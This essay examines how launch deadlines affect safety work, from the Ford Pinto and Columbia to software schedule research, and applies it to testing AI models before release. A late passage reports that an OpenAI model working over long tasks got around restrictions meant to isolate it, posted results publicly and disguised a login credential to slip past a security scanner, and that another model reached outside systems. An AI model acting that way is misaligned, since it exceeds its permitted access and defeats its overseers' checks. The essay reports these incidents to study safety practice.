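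The popular version of the story comes from *Pinto Madness*, a 1977 Mother Jones investigation. It also describes Ford rushing the car into production, but it reports that engineers had seen fuel systems rupture in crash tests before production began. These accounts imply different failures. If nobody did the checks, the danger went unnoticed, but if engineers saw the ruptures and Ford sold the car anyway, people explained the results away or accepted the risk.

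In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the legal scholar Gary Schwartz found much of the popular account wrong. In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* (1999), Lee and Ermann used original documents and interviews to argue that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle. They see the car as the routine outcome of separate departments doing their own jobs.

Ford's famous calculation cannot have guided the launch, because Ford prepared it in 1973, about three years after production began, to oppose a proposed federal rule. It dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered 12.5 million vehicles from all manufacturers. At $11 per vehicle, the modifications would have cost $137 million. Ford valued the benefit of preventing 180 deaths and 180 serious injuries a year at $49.5 million. It used the government's figure of about $200,000 per life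 and did not estimate what it would pay in lawsuits. The document does show that Ford was willing to weigh lives against costs.

Ford had also done crash tests. O'Reilly's *1978* describes two in which moving barriers hit a car from behind at 21 miles per hour and fuel leaked from the tank or the filler pipe. Engineers still approved their components, and the results went to a meeting chaired by two vice presidents. Harley Copp, a former head of crash testing, later testified that top management knew of the results when it decided to produce the car. Lee and Ermann treat Copp's testimony with caution because he was apparently overseas when Ford made crucial early decisions.

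In November 1970, three months after production began, engineers towed a Pinto backwards into a fixed barrier at 21.5 miles per hour and recorded "excessive fuel tank leakage". They were still working out how to conduct such tests, and this one's stated purpose was to develop a procedure. Lee and Ermann found that some engineers considered the data inconclusive, some thought the risk acceptable and others kept their concerns to themselves. Any single account of what "Ford" believed would therefore be misleading.

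The weight and price limits probably had less to do with the tank's position than the popular story suggests. Schwartz cites documents indicating that Ford first planned to put the tank above the axle, then moved it because of difficulties with the hatchback version. The engineer in charge of the design thought the higher position was more dangerous because it brought the fuel closer to the passengers.

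The death toll is also uncertain. Federal regulators counted 27 deaths in Pinto rear-end fires up to 1977, without estimating how many of those people would have survived in a better-designed car. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) sets out Schwartz's comparisons with other small cars:

| Type of accident | Pinto's rate compared with the average for small cars |
|---|---|
| All fatal accidents, 1975 | 8.7% lower |
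| All fatal accidents, 1976 | 4.7% lower |
| Fatal accidents with fire | About 4% lower |
| Fatal rear-end accidents with fire, 1975–80 | About 22% higher |

The Pinto was therefore an ordinary small car with a somewhat worse record in the kind of accident that made it notorious. Even the last figure is rough, because the average includes the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank in the back, and the later years include Pintos with an improved design.

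The deadline may still be partly to blame. By one estimate, Ford took the Pinto from conception to production in 25 months, against an industry average of 43. Another chronology, which puts Ford 18 months into development in January 1969, implies about 37 months. If the shorter estimate is right, Ford saved time by starting to make the production tools while engineers were still designing the car. This froze the basic design, and managers discouraged changes that threatened the price, the weight or the date. A bad crash test at that stage would have been expensive to act on, even for someone who fully understood the result.

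The corrected history partly supports Locke and Latham. Ford had numerical goals for price, weight and timing, but no target for fuel leakage in a rear-end crash, and no federal standard required one. A few months after production began, Ford adopted such a target for its 1973 models, which would have to withstand being hit by a moving barrier at 20 miles per hour. Its engineers then identified several modifications that might make the Pinto safer. In October 1971, Ford's officials decided not to add them to the cars they were already selling and to wait until regulators clarified their plans. The safety goal therefore gave Ford a target for its 1973 models but did not make the company improve the car any sooner.

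Ford's later recall decisions are harder to blame on any launch goal, because the launch was long past and the recall group was following its usual procedure. Dennis Gioia, Ford's recall coordinator in the early 1970s according to Penn State, inherited about 100 active recall campaigns. His group normally recalled a car only if a fault was frequent or clearly traceable to a design defect. After seeing a burned Pinto, Gioia called a meeting, and the group voted unanimously against a recall. It did not know about the crash tests or any cost calculation. Gioia later learned of the tests and called a second meeting, but his colleagues still saw no defect. They believed any car so small and light would crumple in a rear-end collision, and the Pinto met Ford's own standards.

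### Goals for safe behaviour

Safety goals have a good record in factories. In a typical programme, managers and workers list observable acts, such as wearing goggles or keeping a walkway clear. Observers visit regularly and record what percentage are done safely. The group agrees on a target, such as raising the score from 65% to 85%, and tracks its progress on a chart. Field studies since the 1980s have generally found that safe behaviour improves, especially when people get regular feedback.

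These programmes answer part of the critics' complaint that nobody has tested the remedies. Workers who already have production targets can evidently pay more attention to safety when given a specific goal for it. The evidence is better for the listed acts than for accidents, which are rarer and so harder to measure. It also comes from workplaces where people largely agree on what counts as safe work.

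Testers of a new AI model often lack that advantage, since the worst failure may be one nobody has thought to test for. Even for a known failure, it is hard to say how much testing is enough.

Suppose testers run an agent 300 times and it never deletes a file outside its assigned folder. If *p* is the probability of a deletion in one run, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, *n* clean runs give an upper limit of about 3/*n*. But at a rate just under 1%, an agent that customers use for a million such tasks would delete files outside its folder nearly 10,000 times. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 clean runs, and even then the result would hold only if customers' tasks resembled the test.

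"Complete 300 runs by Thursday" is a specific, challenging goal, but a team could meet it without learning whether the model is safe enough to release. If the team comes to equate safety with finishing the runs, it will have followed Locke and Latham's advice to set a safety goal and will sincerely believe it has done its job.

Making safety a condition of launching instead of one more target probably helps. When people have two difficult targets, they tend to favour the one that is easier to measure, as in the stock-selection experiment on quantity and quality. A condition removes that choice, because the team cannot meet the date unless the model passes. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra for falling short of its standards shows that a developer can hold to such a condition close to a planned release. The pressure then shifts to the people who decide what counts as a pass, so they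 need a standard that they cannot easily reinterpret in the final week.

### Learning goals for unfamiliar work

When people don't yet know how to do a complex task, Locke and Latham recommend giving them a learning goal (to discover methods or causes) instead of a performance goal (to reach a result). Both sides of the 2009 dispute cite a 1989 experiment by Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman, in which a performance goal interfered with people's learning to run a simulated air traffic control system. Locke and Latham take such results as a reason to change the kind of goal, while the critics take them as a reason to be wary of goals. Both would still advise against giving a beginner a demanding score to reach.

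A performance goal for an AI safety team might be to get a model through 95% of its tests. A learning goal might be to find five different ways the model can misreport its own work and explain the cause of each. Under the learning goal, a tester who notices an odd log has a reason to follow it up, because it could reveal one of the five. Under the performance goal, the same log is an interruption or a threat to the score. The results of Welsh and colleagues suggest that learning goals may also make reports more honest.

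People can still meet a learning goal, such as finding five faults, without learning enough. A hurried team could describe one fault in five ways, or stop looking after the fifth when there are twelve. The team also needs enough time before the launch to act on what it learns. If it finds the cause of a serious fault on the last afternoon, it can't retrain the model by the launch date, and someone must decide whether to postpone.

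## The case that organizations and incentives shift what counts as safe

The person who decides whether to delay a launch usually has a superior to satisfy, a budget to meet and a record of past successes to look back on. Many researchers who study organizations think these circumstances explain rushed safety work better than individual psychology does. If they are right, replacing that person would change little, because the successor would face the same pressures and see the same record.

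These researchers offer two explanations that are easy to confuse. According to the incentives explanation, people see a risk and take it because the organization punishes lateness now, while any harm would come later, if at all, and fall partly on others. In the norms explanation, a group gradually changes its idea of what is safe until its members no longer recognize a serious risk.

### Shortcuts that developers take knowingly

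INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes a team that was running late installing software in a new factory. The developers met the deadline by taking a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their part in it would be less obvious. The software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

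The example comes from a mathematical model that Robert Austin of Harvard Business School built in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). Two developers work for the same manager. Each receives a task whose deadline is unrealistic with probability *p*. A developer with a realistic deadline does good work. A developer with an unrealistic one must either report a delay or take a shortcut, a deliberate flaw that saves time and that the manager can't detect. Neither developer knows whether the other's deadline is realistic.

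In Austin's model, a developer who reports a delay while the other delivers on time looks bad and suffers a career penalty, *C*. If both report delays, neither looks worse and there is no penalty. A shortcut damages the company's reputation, which harms each developer by a smaller amount, *Q*, so the developers care about quality but care more about not looking bad.

Suppose a developer has an unrealistic deadline and expects the other to be honest about delays. The other will be on time with probability 1 − *p*, so reporting a delay costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, while a shortcut costs *Q* for certain. Honesty is at least as good as a shortcut when

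(1 − *p*) × *C* ≤ *Q*, or equivalently *p* ≥ 1 − *Q*/*C*

If *C* is 4 and *Q* is 2, the threshold is 0.5. When 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, the penalty for reporting a delay is 2.4, so the developer takes the shortcut. At 60%, the penalty falls to 1.6 and the developer reports the delay.

This leads to Austin's surprising result that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting deadlines so tight that developers often miss them. If everyone is often late, being late carries little stigma. Austin advises managers to keep two sets of dates, adding time to their best estimates when planning and subtracting time from them when setting deadlines for developers.

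But developers do better by being honest only if each expects the other to be honest. If 60% of deadlines are unrealistic and the other developer takes shortcuts, a developer loses 5.2 by reporting a delay and 2.6 by taking a shortcut (assuming, as in the experiments below, that each loses 3 when both take shortcuts). A team used to taking shortcuts might therefore keep taking them however tight its deadlines become.

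*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports the first laboratory tests of the model, two experiments with software students. The penalties in both put the threshold at 0.5. In one, 48 students repeatedly chose between reporting a delay and taking a shortcut, without writing any software. In the other, 124 students did small web-programming tasks. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

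| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Unrealistic deadlines that led to a shortcut | All tasks that ended in a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Choices only | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| Choices only | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| Choices only | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| Programming | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| Programming | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| Programming | 90% | 40% | 36% |

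As Austin predicted, students facing an unrealistic deadline were less likely to take a shortcut when such deadlines were very common. But shortcuts didn't disappear at the threshold, and they nearly vanished only in the second half of the choice experiment, among students who faced unrealistic deadlines 90% of the time.

The programming experiment is less encouraging for managers. When unrealistic deadlines were very frequent, each one was less likely to cause a shortcut, but there were so many more of them that the total number of shortcuts, which is what hurts customers, rose. Basten and colleagues also concede that making 90% of deadlines unrealistic might be unworkable. It would be especially awkward for public launch dates, because suppliers and customers can't plan around dates the company usually misses.

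Austin's explanation of why people take shortcuts is more convincing than the proposed solution, and it also fits research on factory safety. *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety* (Lyneis and Madnick, 2009) cites Dov Zohar and Ido Erev's argument that people neglect safety in routine work because the harm is delayed, rare or uncertain, and falls partly on others. Fear of an accident is then too weak to keep people careful, and safe behaviour depends largely on what managers demand and reward.

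### Drift toward the boundary

Incentives can also lead an organization into danger without anyone knowingly taking a harmful shortcut. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first puts the company out of business, crossing the second gives staff more work than they will accept, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

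Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from financial failure. Workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push the work toward the safety boundary. People also keep varying how they work in small ways, which Rasmussen compares to Brownian motion, the random jiggling of particles in a liquid. Under these pressures, they tend to keep the variations that save money or effort, so the work drifts toward the boundary. Safety campaigns push in the other direction.

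The drift is hard to notice because some boundaries are easier to see than others. Costs appear in every monthly account and workers know when they are tired, but a company may get no clear sign of how close it is to an accident. Suppose an AI developer spends twenty days on its first safety review and cuts one day from each review after that. If nothing goes wrong, the eleventh review will take ten days, even though each manager cut only one day and nobody decided to halve the review.

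Rasmussen applies the model to the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks carried excess loads and the company let too many passengers aboard. Operations managers put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a route where it needed a different docking procedure. People in each department were trying to save money or time, and none could see how much the others had already weakened the ship's defences against an accident.

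This explains how an organization can take a risk that no individual chose. But Rasmussen's examples, which also include Bhopal and Chernobyl, are all disasters, so we can't learn from them how many companies drifted some distance and then stopped, or never drifted. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but it is weak evidence that real companies behave this way, because its builders programmed in the pressures Rasmussen described. A stronger test would track how far working practice departs from the written standard in many companies, before anyone knows which will have an accident.

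### How an anomaly becomes normal

Diane Vaughan's theory of the "normalization of deviance", a term she coined in a study of the 1986 accident to the space shuttle Challenger, explains how people's judgment changes during such a drift. In Vaughan's account, the process begins when a part behaves in a way that its design ruled out. Engineers study the damage, conclude that the machine can tolerate it and approve the next flight. When the same thing happens again, they have a precedent, and the anomaly now looks like expected behaviour. A somewhat larger anomaly then seems only a little outside past experience. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) compares that body of experience to "an elastic waistband".

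Unlike Austin's developers, these engineers have no shortcut to hide. They record the anomaly and their reasons for accepting it in official documents. New colleagues later read these documents as proof that someone has already dealt with the problem.

Experiments on near misses suggest why the precedent is so persuasive. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. When they asked people to judge the managers of space missions, participants rated those whose missions had been saved by luck much like those whose missions had simply succeeded. In a further experiment, they gave everyone data about failures but told only some participants about earlier near misses, to examine what knowing about a near miss adds to knowing the odds.

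Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate, and argue that a near miss lowers the felt risk because people count it as a success. In a later paper, Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin report that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimate later danger and make riskier decisions (abstract in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). This finding is direct evidence that past luck can change risk perception as well as risk tolerance.

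Participants in such experiments mostly judge written scenarios, but people do something similar with their own money. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck were more willing to let their flood insurance lapse.

### Columbia and the foam

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its left wing during the launch sixteen days earlier. NASA had known for more than twenty years that foam came off the shuttle's external fuel tank.

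The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. The tiles that shielded the shuttle from the heat of re-entry were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. Yet on Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that if they had expected this, they would have found it difficult to clear the shuttle for flight.

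But Columbia had landed safely, and NASA kept flying. Over the whole programme, shuttles returned with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles. Staff came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem and described them as "in-family", meaning within past experience.

The most worrying pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, a thick wedge near the front attachment between the shuttle and the tank. After one piece came off in 1992, inspectors found the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another said that the foam loss was not a safety issue. Only the first description admits a danger. The Board found that managers later confused the two, so we can't tell from the official record which one any particular manager believed.

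There was some reason to think the danger was small. In 1990 the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that tile failure would destroy a shuttle on about one flight in 1,000. They attributed 40% of that risk to debris, or about one flight in 2,500. But their study covered only the tiles, not the front edges of the wings, which were made of a different material.

### The February 2004 date

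In 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and the White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation. To regain their confidence, NASA promised to complete the core of the American part of the station by launching a section called Node 2. Planners chose 19 February 2004 as the launch date. By all accounts the date was realistic when NASA approved it, and managers assumed they could move it if necessary.

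Then delays used up the spare time. In the summer of 2002, NASA grounded the whole fleet because of technical problems. To meet the date, it now had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than sixteen months. Managers planned to have staff work through holidays, arranged for a third shift, and cut back some tests.

The managers of the shuttle and station programmes briefed NASA's new head, Sean O'Keefe, every month. More than half of their slides were typically about how many spare days were left before the Node 2 launch. Headquarters also sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch date. An organization can narrow its leaders' attention this way, however they think as individuals, because an executive who sees the remaining days every month and hardly ever hears about foam will naturally think more about the schedule.

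By December 2002, managers expected Node 2 to launch one to two months late, but the official target stayed the same. If managers also used that target as their reference point, expecting to miss it would have made a gamble to save time more tempting.

### The October warning and the last flight

On 7 October 2002, a piece of foam about twelve inches long came off the bipod ramp during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis and hit one of its boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the event as an In-Flight Anomaly, which would have required engineers to resolve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. Shuttle managers had given that status to every earlier bipod loss that they knew about, but this time they only asked for a study. They wanted the results by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November, and they later postponed the study until after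 Columbia's flight as well.

At a review on 31 October, managers saw slides that gave reasons why it was safe to keep flying. One was that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known losses from the bipod ramp. Another, which was wrong, was that the ramp's design had not changed recently. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area. The Board later found such losses on about 10% of the flights for which it had good pictures. The safety office had left out three earlier losses and had assumed that the right ramp, which was never seen to lose foam, was as likely to lose it as the left.

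The number 112 also made the evidence look stronger than it was, because most of those flights had no known bipod loss. The calculation that gave a limit of 1% for 300 clean test runs gives a limit of about 63% for three harmless losses, so those losses were compatible with a very dangerous fault.

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. After 82 seconds, foam from the bipod ramp hit its left wing at about 500 miles per hour. Photo analysts noticed the strike the next day and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. NASA staff requested them three times, but managers decided not to seek them.

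Engineers estimated the damage with a computer model tested only on much smaller debris. The foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. Managers expected the engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous, which was nearly impossible without the pictures. NASA later concluded that if managers had known of the damage within the first week, a rescue by Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible.

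### What the managers believed

Messages from the time suggest that some people involved sincerely thought the foam was harmless. The day after the launch, before anyone had analysed the strike, a manager at NASA's main shuttle contractor wrote in an email that the piece did not look big enough "to pose any serious threat". Even after the accident, the head of the shuttle programme told reporters that foam was an unlikely cause.

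The evidence about Linda Ham, who led the management team for Columbia's flight, is harder to interpret. During the flight, Ham wrote that the reasoning presented in October "was lousy then and still is". Ham had attended the October meeting and not objected. The message shows that one important decision maker knew how weak the written case for safety was. It doesn't show that Ham thought the foam was dangerous, because a person can reject an argument and still accept its conclusion. Most of Ham's questions about the foam strike concerned its implications for the next flight.

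The physicist Richard Feynman compared flying shuttles with known faults to playing Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the comparison because someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's staff assessed one launch at a time and each decision seemed correct to them. But its report also describes managers as gambling, because they had accepted so many small risks that they no longer knew the total. The two statements are compatible, since people can gamble without realizing it.

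The Board was less certain about the effect of the schedule. In one passage of its report, it stated that the Node 2 goal encouraged managers to keep flying after the October strike. But in its conclusion it wrote only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both the October strike and the one on Columbia.

In *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, Cowing (2003) reports that Harold Gehman, chairman of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, said every manager denied there had been schedule pressure, while every worker reported a lot of it. The Board believed the workers, but both groups may have been sincere, because the people who set a date don't necessarily feel it as pressure. One employee thought that the schedule probably affected decisions "subconsciously", which is plausible, but an employee couldn't observe that in someone else.

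In SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference on the Space Shuttle Columbia* (2003), a reporter asked O'Keefe about the date, and he accepted accountability for everything that happened at the agency. This was not an admission that the date had changed any particular decision. Wallace, a member of the Board, was cautious even about the screen saver, saying in remarks published by SpaceRef that there was a line between building morale and "another subtle form of pressure".

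The Board could not show that the date made any individual think the foam less dangerous. NASA had been accepting foam strikes for about twenty years before it chose the date, so the date can't have created the belief that they were harmless. At most, it explains why managers took the October strike less seriously than earlier ones. Another deadline could also explain that, because the astronauts on the station would exceed their limit of 180 days in orbit if the next flight slipped past early December. The Board also had no estimates of the danger from the same managers before and after the date was set, which would have shown whether their perception had changed.

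The schedule could have contributed to the accident even if it changed nobody's beliefs. When Columbia took off, the study of the October strike was unfinished. With more time between flights, managers could have read its results before deciding whether to launch.

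## The case that short testing and firm dates can be sound

More time between flights would have helped NASA because its engineers had a specific study to finish. A team without such a task may gain little from extra time. In the 1950s, the writer C. Northcote Parkinson proposed that work expands to fill the time available. If that is true of safety reviews, delaying a launch by a month may only produce the same review more slowly.

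### What deadlines do for software teams

In *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003) examined projects that an information technology firm ran between 1984 and 1994. They measured schedule pressure as the percentage by which managers cut a team's own time estimate. After adjusting for size and complexity, they found that projects finished soonest when managers had cut the estimate by 55%, and took longest when pressure was very low or very high. Pressure had no statistically significant effect on the number of defects.

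The sample was small, however, and could easily have missed a real effect on quality. The best cut may also have been so large because teams asked for much more time than they needed.

Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, repeated the test at a much larger company that tried to keep bias out of its estimates. They found that budget pressure had a U-shaped effect on development time. Projects went faster when managers tightened the budget somewhat, and slower when they tightened it too much. They found no such curve for schedule pressure, and suggest that clients' involvement in the work may have reduced the benefits of that pressure. A manager therefore can't take 55%, or any other figure, as the right amount to cut.

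*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 102 papers. Among those that measured results, seven found that time pressure made work more efficient, two found that it did so up to a point, and two found the opposite. Nine found that pressure harmed quality, and three found that it improved quality. Two of those three results could easily be due to chance, and the third is a simple correlation that the review reports one way in its text and the opposite way in its table. The evidence in favour of deadlines is therefore mostly about speed.

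Kuutila and colleagues suspect that quality falls because people spend less time on the work. If so, a company could make up for a short schedule with more people. In one experiment they describe, 130 students tested software by hand. Those with a time limit found fewer defects each but more per hour. The researchers calculated that pooling the work of several hurried testers would uncover 71% more defects for the same total effort, although someone would have to remove the duplicates. A developer might similarly give five testers two days each instead of one tester ten days. This should work for faults that a person can find quickly, but all five might miss one that takes a week to track down.

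Time pressure can also make people more candid. In another experiment in the review, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and more likely to feel personally responsible for reporting it. But a separate study found that testers and developers communicated less when time was short.

*Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) reports a survey of 119 software developers that found better decisions in teams that experienced time pressure as stimulating. However, the survey measured decision quality by the team's confidence and agreement, and a team that has sincerely misjudged a risk could score well on both.

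Edbert and colleagues studied 371 releases from eight open-source projects with regular release dates. They used a program to estimate each project's technical debt, the time it would take to repair hasty or untidy code. In some projects this debt grew before more than half of the releases, while others kept it roughly level. A fixed date evidently doesn't force a team to write worse code, although untidy code is only a rough guide to whether a product is dangerous.

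Evidence from other workplaces is less favourable. Kuutila and colleagues discuss a telecom company where time pressure was the root cause of 40% of defects. *Effects of Schedule Pressure on Construction Performance* (2006), a survey of 102 practitioners at 38 building sites in Singapore, found that lost productivity and poorer quality could cancel out the gains from working faster. The practitioners blamed cut corners and work done in the wrong order, among other things.

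### Several deadlines instead of one

The number of deadlines may matter as much as how tight they are. Van Oorschot, Sengupta and van Wassenhove (2009), in *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, simulated a team of about five people writing satellite software in 260 working days. The team didn't know about 35% of the tasks at the start. The researchers divided the project into equal parts, each with its own due date, and counted the errors still undetected at the end.

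| Deadlines | Working days between them | Undetected errors | Undetected errors if customers change their requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 239 | 239 |
| 2 | 130 | 198 | 201 |
| 5 | 52 | 160 | 191 |
| 9 | 29 | 189 | 401 |
| 13 | 20 | 416 | 839 |

With a single deadline, the team works for 137 days before it realizes it is short of time. It then works overtime until it is exhausted, and makes more mistakes. With six deadlines, it notices the problem after 33 days, while it can still catch up gradually. With thirteen, each deadline arrives before the team has recovered from the last, and unfinished work piles up.

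A later version of the simulation again favoured intervals of two to three months. INSEAD Knowledge's *If Agile Isn't Working, Don't Blame Your Team (Right Away)* reports 163 undetected errors and 26% lower costs at that pace, compared with 263 errors at a faster one. Both versions build on the same earlier model, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. Its designers assumed that pressure causes errors and exhaustion, so the simulation shows only where the costs and benefits balance under those assumptions.

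An AI developer could use the idea by giving the safety review its own intermediate dates, such as one for agreeing on the tests and another for the first results. The team would then discover a missing test well before the launch. The simulation's results are less encouraging for a company that releases models every few weeks, because such a company resembles the team with thirteen deadlines. Kuutila and colleagues describe a large software company whose teams met their release dates more often after it added unallocated time between periods of development.

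### Fitting a review into fewer days

Developers also argue that the number of days is a poor measure of a safety review, because automated tests run quickly. A person who reads 50 test conversations a day needs 20 days to read 1,000. If each conversation takes a model ten minutes, 1,000 copies running at once can finish them in ten minutes, and a grading program can score them soon afterwards. A one-week review today could therefore include far more testing than a month-long review did a few years ago.

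Automation helps less when people have to interpret the results. If a company keeps the automated tests but drops the slower expert studies that check them, it can run thousands of tests without knowing whether they are any good.

Another way to save time is to start testing before the model is finished. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes running evaluations "throughout model training". Suppose a review takes twenty days, including twelve for writing tests, learning how the model behaves and investigating faults. If testers do that work on an earlier version, eight days with the finished model may be enough. But the team must repeat any work that later training has made out of date, and it can't know how much that is until it has tested the finished model.

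Finding a problem early also leaves more time to respond. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company had also tightened controls on its research systems after an unreleased model gained access to outside systems during an internal hacking test. If OpenAI had made a similar discovery in the last week before a launch, the safety work would have conflicted with the release date.

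### What clean test runs can prove

After *n* clean runs, as in the example of the agent that never deleted a stray file, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The figure comes from finding the rate *p* at which testers would have only a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this an upper limit with 95% confidence. The true rate may be much lower, or zero.

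For 1,000 clean runs, the limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, which still allows up to 30,000 failures a day if people use the model ten million times a day. The last column of the table assumes that each run takes ten minutes and that 1,000 copies of the model run at once.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with ten million uses | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
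| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 10 minutes |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 5 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 | About 7 days |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 | About 7 months |

A company with 30,000 copies instead of 1,000 could finish even the testing in the last row in a week. This strongly supports the claim that a short review can be thorough, as long as testers know what failure they are looking for.

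The calculation also assumes that the grading program detects every failure. If it detects only a fraction *d* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*n* × *d*). A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the limit for 1,000 clean runs to 0.6%. If nobody has thought of a particular failure and the grader can't detect it, *d* is zero for that failure, and no number of clean runs gives a limit. Running tests in parallel can't replace the time people need to notice something odd, work out what it means and write a test for it.

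The runs must also be independent. If testers run 50 tasks 20 times each, they have 1,000 runs but only 50 tasks. When failure depends mainly on the task, the upper limit on the share of tasks that cause failures is closer to 3/50, or 6%.

Finally, the tests must resemble real use. Suppose customers give a model ten million tasks a day, 1% of those tasks run for many hours, and the model fails on a tenth of the long ones. It will fail on 10,000 long tasks a day, and tests that include only short tasks won't reveal those failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) accepts that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those in actual use.

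### Faults that appear only in use

OpenAI's answer to that problem is iterative deployment. The company initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. It then expected artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive suddenly. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and argues that developers can best make the next one safe by learning from the current one. In its view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". After two years of giving outsiders access to its early language models, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from the forms it had feared most.

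Real use also exposes rare faults faster than testing. If a fault occurs once in a million uses, 1,000 test runs have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. If customers run ten million tasks on the first day, it will occur about ten times, although someone still has to notice it. In a limited release with 10,000 tasks a day, it would occur only about once in 100 days. A limited release therefore reduces harm but takes longer to expose rare faults, so it is better suited to finding common faults that the tests left out.

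OpenAI found faults of this kind in 2026, when staff began using a model designed to work alone for long periods. The company had told the model to post some results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public project it was working on required posting them on a public website. The model followed the project's instructions, getting around the restrictions meant to isolate it. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. Earlier models had usually given up when blocked, and OpenAI's existing tests had not captured the new model's persistence.

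OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

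The episode is good evidence that use reveals problems testers have not imagined. It is weaker evidence for a short review before a public launch, because OpenAI found these faults in a limited, monitored trial among its own staff, which is a further stage of testing and takes time. OpenAI also based its conclusion about the repair on its own replay and severity ratings.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that AI is improving exponentially and that precautions can stop working when a new model differs in an important way. A developer that waits for visible harm will then respond too late. The long-running model partly supports this criticism, since tests that had suited its predecessors did not work on it. But the limited trial revealed the change before OpenAI gave more people access.

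Iterative deployment could also make it easier for a team to misjudge its own work in good faith. Testers who expect monitoring to catch whatever they miss may regard a thin review as adequate. They are right only if the monitoring works and someone is ready to restrict or withdraw the model.

### Harms that later fixes cannot undo

The argument depends on harms being small enough to correct afterwards. The number of incidents before a repair is roughly the number of uses a day multiplied by the failure rate and the days until the repair. With ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and three days to fix the fault, there will be about 300 incidents. The company can apologize and pay compensation for 300 wrong restaurant bookings, but the repair would come too late if even one incident gave someone the missing step for making a biological weapon.

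OpenAI's long-running model posted a faster way to train a small language model as an entry in a public competition. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other competitors had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The method was harmless, but stolen data or code for a cyberattack could spread in the same way.

OpenAI accepts much of this. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company gives special attention to abilities that could cause severe harm that is "instantaneous or irremediable", and requires safeguards against such harm before release. It also concedes that failures missed in testing may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex tasks. It adds that some future risks may be unacceptable even relative to a model's benefits, in which case it might give access only to trusted users, or release tools the model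 has developed instead of the model itself. OpenAI has also promised to support international work on when AI development "should slow or stop".

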